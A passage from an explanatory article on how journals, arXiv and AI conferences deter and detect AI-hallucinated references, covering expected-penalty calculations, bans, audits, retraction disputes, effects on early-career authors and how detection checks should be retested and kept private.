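| None | 1.6 hours | 2 hours | Yes |
| The journal audits half of submissions | 4 hours | 2 hours | No |
| The penalty is worth 200 hours | 3.2 hours | 2 hours | No |
| A free tool cuts her check to five minutes | 1.6 hours | 5 minutes | No |
| A better chatbot cuts the chance of a fake to 1% | 0.16 hours | 2 hours | Yes |

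In the last row, a better model makes carelessness more attractive because the author is much less likely to be caught. Fakes would be rarer, but she would have less reason to look for the ones that remain.

Sakai and colleagues favour giving authors free toolkits and checks to run before they submit, without adding penalties. Many authors don't check now. Tay cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% said they pasted in reference data without checking it.

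### Sanctions in force

arXiv announced the best-known penalty in May 2026. Authors face a one-year ban if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check AI output, such as hallucinated references or a chatbot's leftover comments. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced it in a thread on X. Dietterich told Nature that arXiv was publicising its sanctions to deter authors, which makes sense because deterrence depends on what authors believe the risk to be.

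According to Dietterich, after the ban, authors must have each paper accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting it. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder policy to CERN Courier (2026). Authors can ask for reinstatement after the one-year ban, only some must show peer-reviewed work, and the restriction typically ends after three such papers. arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm and through readers' complaints.

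Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that this is enough. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Richardson points out that thousands of arXiv papers a year contain hallucinated references. Staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If they pursue only a few, *q* in the formula would be low, and the risk to any one author would be too small to matter.

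Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told Nature there is informal evidence that a few people produce much of the slop. If so, banning them could help a lot. Bans would do less to reduce hallucinated references, which Zhao and colleagues found spread thinly across many papers.

No one seems to have published a measurement yet of whether the ban has reduced fake references. A separate arXiv rule shows how hard it is to reduce volume this way. Since 1 October 2026, each submitter may post only two new papers a month, but *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported 42,000 new papers that October, up from about 27,700 in October 2025. *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers* (2026) points out that a paper counts only against the person who submits it, so a team can spread its papers across several members while a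 lone author can't.

Conferences can audit every paper, because all the papers arrive by one deadline.

| Conference | What the organisers do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ACL 2026 | Software flagged references in accepted papers, and senior reviewers and chairs confirmed each case | Rejection of over 100 accepted papers, with normal resubmission |
| ICLR 2026 | Treat hallucinated references as a violation of the ethics code | Rejection without review |
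| EMNLP 2026 | GPTZero scans every reference, and chairs and senior reviewers check the flags | Possible rejection, and a possible bar on all the authors for 2026 and 2027 |

ACL's chairs rejected papers for invented references after the papers had passed peer review, although they knew some authors might have booked travel. They applied the rule whether a person or a model had invented the reference. ICLR had warned authors beforehand that they were responsible for whatever a model wrote. The EMNLP terms come from GPTZero, which sells the scanning software and has a reason to stress the danger.

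Sakai and colleagues had argued against such penalties before ACL acted. They wrote that the errors can be honest mistakes and that reviewers had accepted the papers for their contributions, so authors should be encouraged to publish corrections.

### Retract or correct

Journals face the same choice after publication. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, argued in a commentary on the *Lancet* audit that any paper with a hallucinated reference should be retracted. They hope this would make authors check their references more carefully. David Resnik, an integrity researcher at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that retraction should depend on the citation's role in the study's results. Topaz, who led the audit, agrees with Resnik. One paper in the audit had 18 apparently fabricated references out of 30. Topaz would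 retract a paper whose conclusions rest on such references, but prefers a public correction for one or two incidental ones.

This dispute rests on a factual disagreement about whether a fake reference is a sign of problems in the rest of a paper. Dietterich made the case for suspicion to Nature, asking what other errors authors let through if they miss ones this easy to catch. Resnik's position makes more sense if a fake reference in the introduction is unrelated to the quality of the data. *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, raises the same question about at least 53 accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers and notes that the conference's board seemed unsure what to do. Someone could test this by comparing how often papers with and without a fake reference contain other errors, such as real citations that don't support the claim. If the rates were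 similar, retraction would be hard to defend as protection for readers, though it might still deter fake references.

The dispute has had little practical effect so far. By February 2026, publishers had not acted on over 98% of the affected papers in the audit, though some were only weeks old, so that share may fall. If 2% of fakes led to retraction, an author with a 10% chance of a fake would face an expected penalty of 0.10 × 0.02 × *F*. That would equal the two hours she saves only if avoiding a retraction were worth 1,000 hours of work to her. Acting on more cases would probably deter more than settling on the harsher punishment.

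### Newcomers and people wrongly flagged

Zhao and colleagues found hallucinated references especially often in papers by small and early-career teams, so penalties will fall heavily on them. A ban is also worse for a newcomer, who may struggle to get the peer-reviewed acceptance that arXiv can require afterwards.

Another arXiv rule shows how large such effects can be. Since January 2026, an institutional email address alone has not been enough for first-time submitters, and more of them need an established author to vouch for them. Wang (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of Gatekeeping in Open Science*, estimates that this cut the number of new submitters by about 13%. In fields where researchers have few co-authors, such as economics and quantitative biology, nearly half the expected newcomers did not submit, while physics hardly changed. A comparison with bioRxiv suggests that many posted their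 work elsewhere. Natalie Khalil, who founded a company that uses AI to assist peer review, predicted that authors banned by arXiv would do so too. Dietterich replied that arXiv should not host irresponsible work just because it can be published elsewhere.

An author without connections can avoid the ban by checking her references, which is one advantage it has over the vouching rule. Anna Abalkina, a research integrity specialist at the Free University of Berlin, says that the ban mainly targets paper mills, companies that sell authorship of papers, and that authors can appeal.

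Milder penalties would also help newcomers, and they can deter as well as harsh ones if audits are common. In the example above, a penalty worth 100 hours deters only if the journal audits more than a quarter of submissions. If it audits them all, any penalty worth more than 25 hours is enough, and having a paper sent back may be that severe. *Position* (2026), which proposes a credit system for conference reviewers, makes a related case for graduated penalties. Organisers can use a punishment as harsh as rejection only in extreme cases with clear proof, so most poor work goes unpunished. The CVPR 2025 conference rejected just 19 papers under its rule against irresponsible reviewers.

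Wrongful flags are unfair, and they also weaken the deterrent. Let *f* be the chance that an audit punishes an author whose list has no fakes. Careful authors then risk a penalty too, and checking brings less benefit, so the condition becomes

*h* × *q* × (*s* − *f*) × *F* > *g*

If audits punish clean reference lists as often as bad ones, authors gain nothing by checking their references. Punishing authors based on the raw output of today's tools would come close to that. The tool with the fewest false alarms in Badalova and Mayr's test wrongly flagged 20 of 71 good references. At that rate, almost every list of 40 good references would contain at least one false flag.

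Human confirmation, as at ACL, sharply reduces *f* but won't bring it to zero. If one in 10,000 of the roughly 40,000 papers that arXiv now receives each month led to a wrongful ban, four papers a month would be affected, and arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible. Authors accused over a reference can clear themselves by producing the cited work, but those accused of sounding like AI have no such proof, which is a good reason to base penalties on references rather than style.

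arXiv makes an exception for people who never agreed to be authors. Sigurðsson described cases in which submitters had added a whole scientific collaboration without telling it.

### Retesting, retiring and hiding checks

Filter builders should plan from the start to keep testing their checks. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that plenty of tools exist, and that the hard part is testing them and putting them into service, especially given "their short useful lifetime, as AI tools evolve and users react".

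The number of flags is a poor guide to whether a check still works. Suppose 10% of the claims in a stream are bad, and a style tell changes as follows (the numbers are made up):

| Out of 1,000 claims | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Bad claims flagged | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Good claims flagged | 45 of 900 | 180 of 900 |
| Total flags | 105 | 210 |
| Likelihood ratio | 12 | 1.5 |
| Precision | 57% | 14% |

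The check raises twice as many flags in June, but six in seven are now wrong. To discover this, the builder needs people to verify a fresh random sample of claims. A sample of 300 would contain about 30 bad claims. If the check caught nine of those, it could be catching anywhere from about 15% to 49% of bad claims overall. That range is wide, but it is enough to show a fall from 60%. It makes sense to repeat this test on a schedule and after each major model release, because a new model can change the style of the whole stream within weeks.

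The builder should remove a check from the filter once its likelihood ratio falls close to 1, even if the check takes almost no resources to run. Its flags still take up reviewers' time, and reviewers who keep seeing wrong flags may stop taking the correct ones seriously. The builder can keep recording the check's results in the background in case it becomes useful again, which might happen if writers stop trying to evade it.

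Whether to announce a check depends on what a writer has to do to pass it. Publishers can announce that they look up references, because the easiest way to pass is to cite real works. The same goes for requiring writers to quote a supporting passage. Telling writers that the filter looks for certain words only teaches them to avoid those words. It is better to keep word checks and exact cut-offs private.

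The ICML 2026 conference banned AI-written reviews and used watermarks, hidden marks that reveal a model's involvement, to detect them. According to *Position*, the watermarks flagged about 1% of all reviews, and the organisers rejected about 2% of submissions over such violations. These watermarks mainly catch people who don't know to look for them, so they will probably catch fewer next time.

Secret checks are harder to challenge. Anyone who faces a penalty should see the evidence, but showing it reveals the check. A filter can avoid revealing its checks by using them only to choose which items a person examines, and basing any penalty on what that person finds. It should also pick some items at random, because writers can't learn to avoid random selection.
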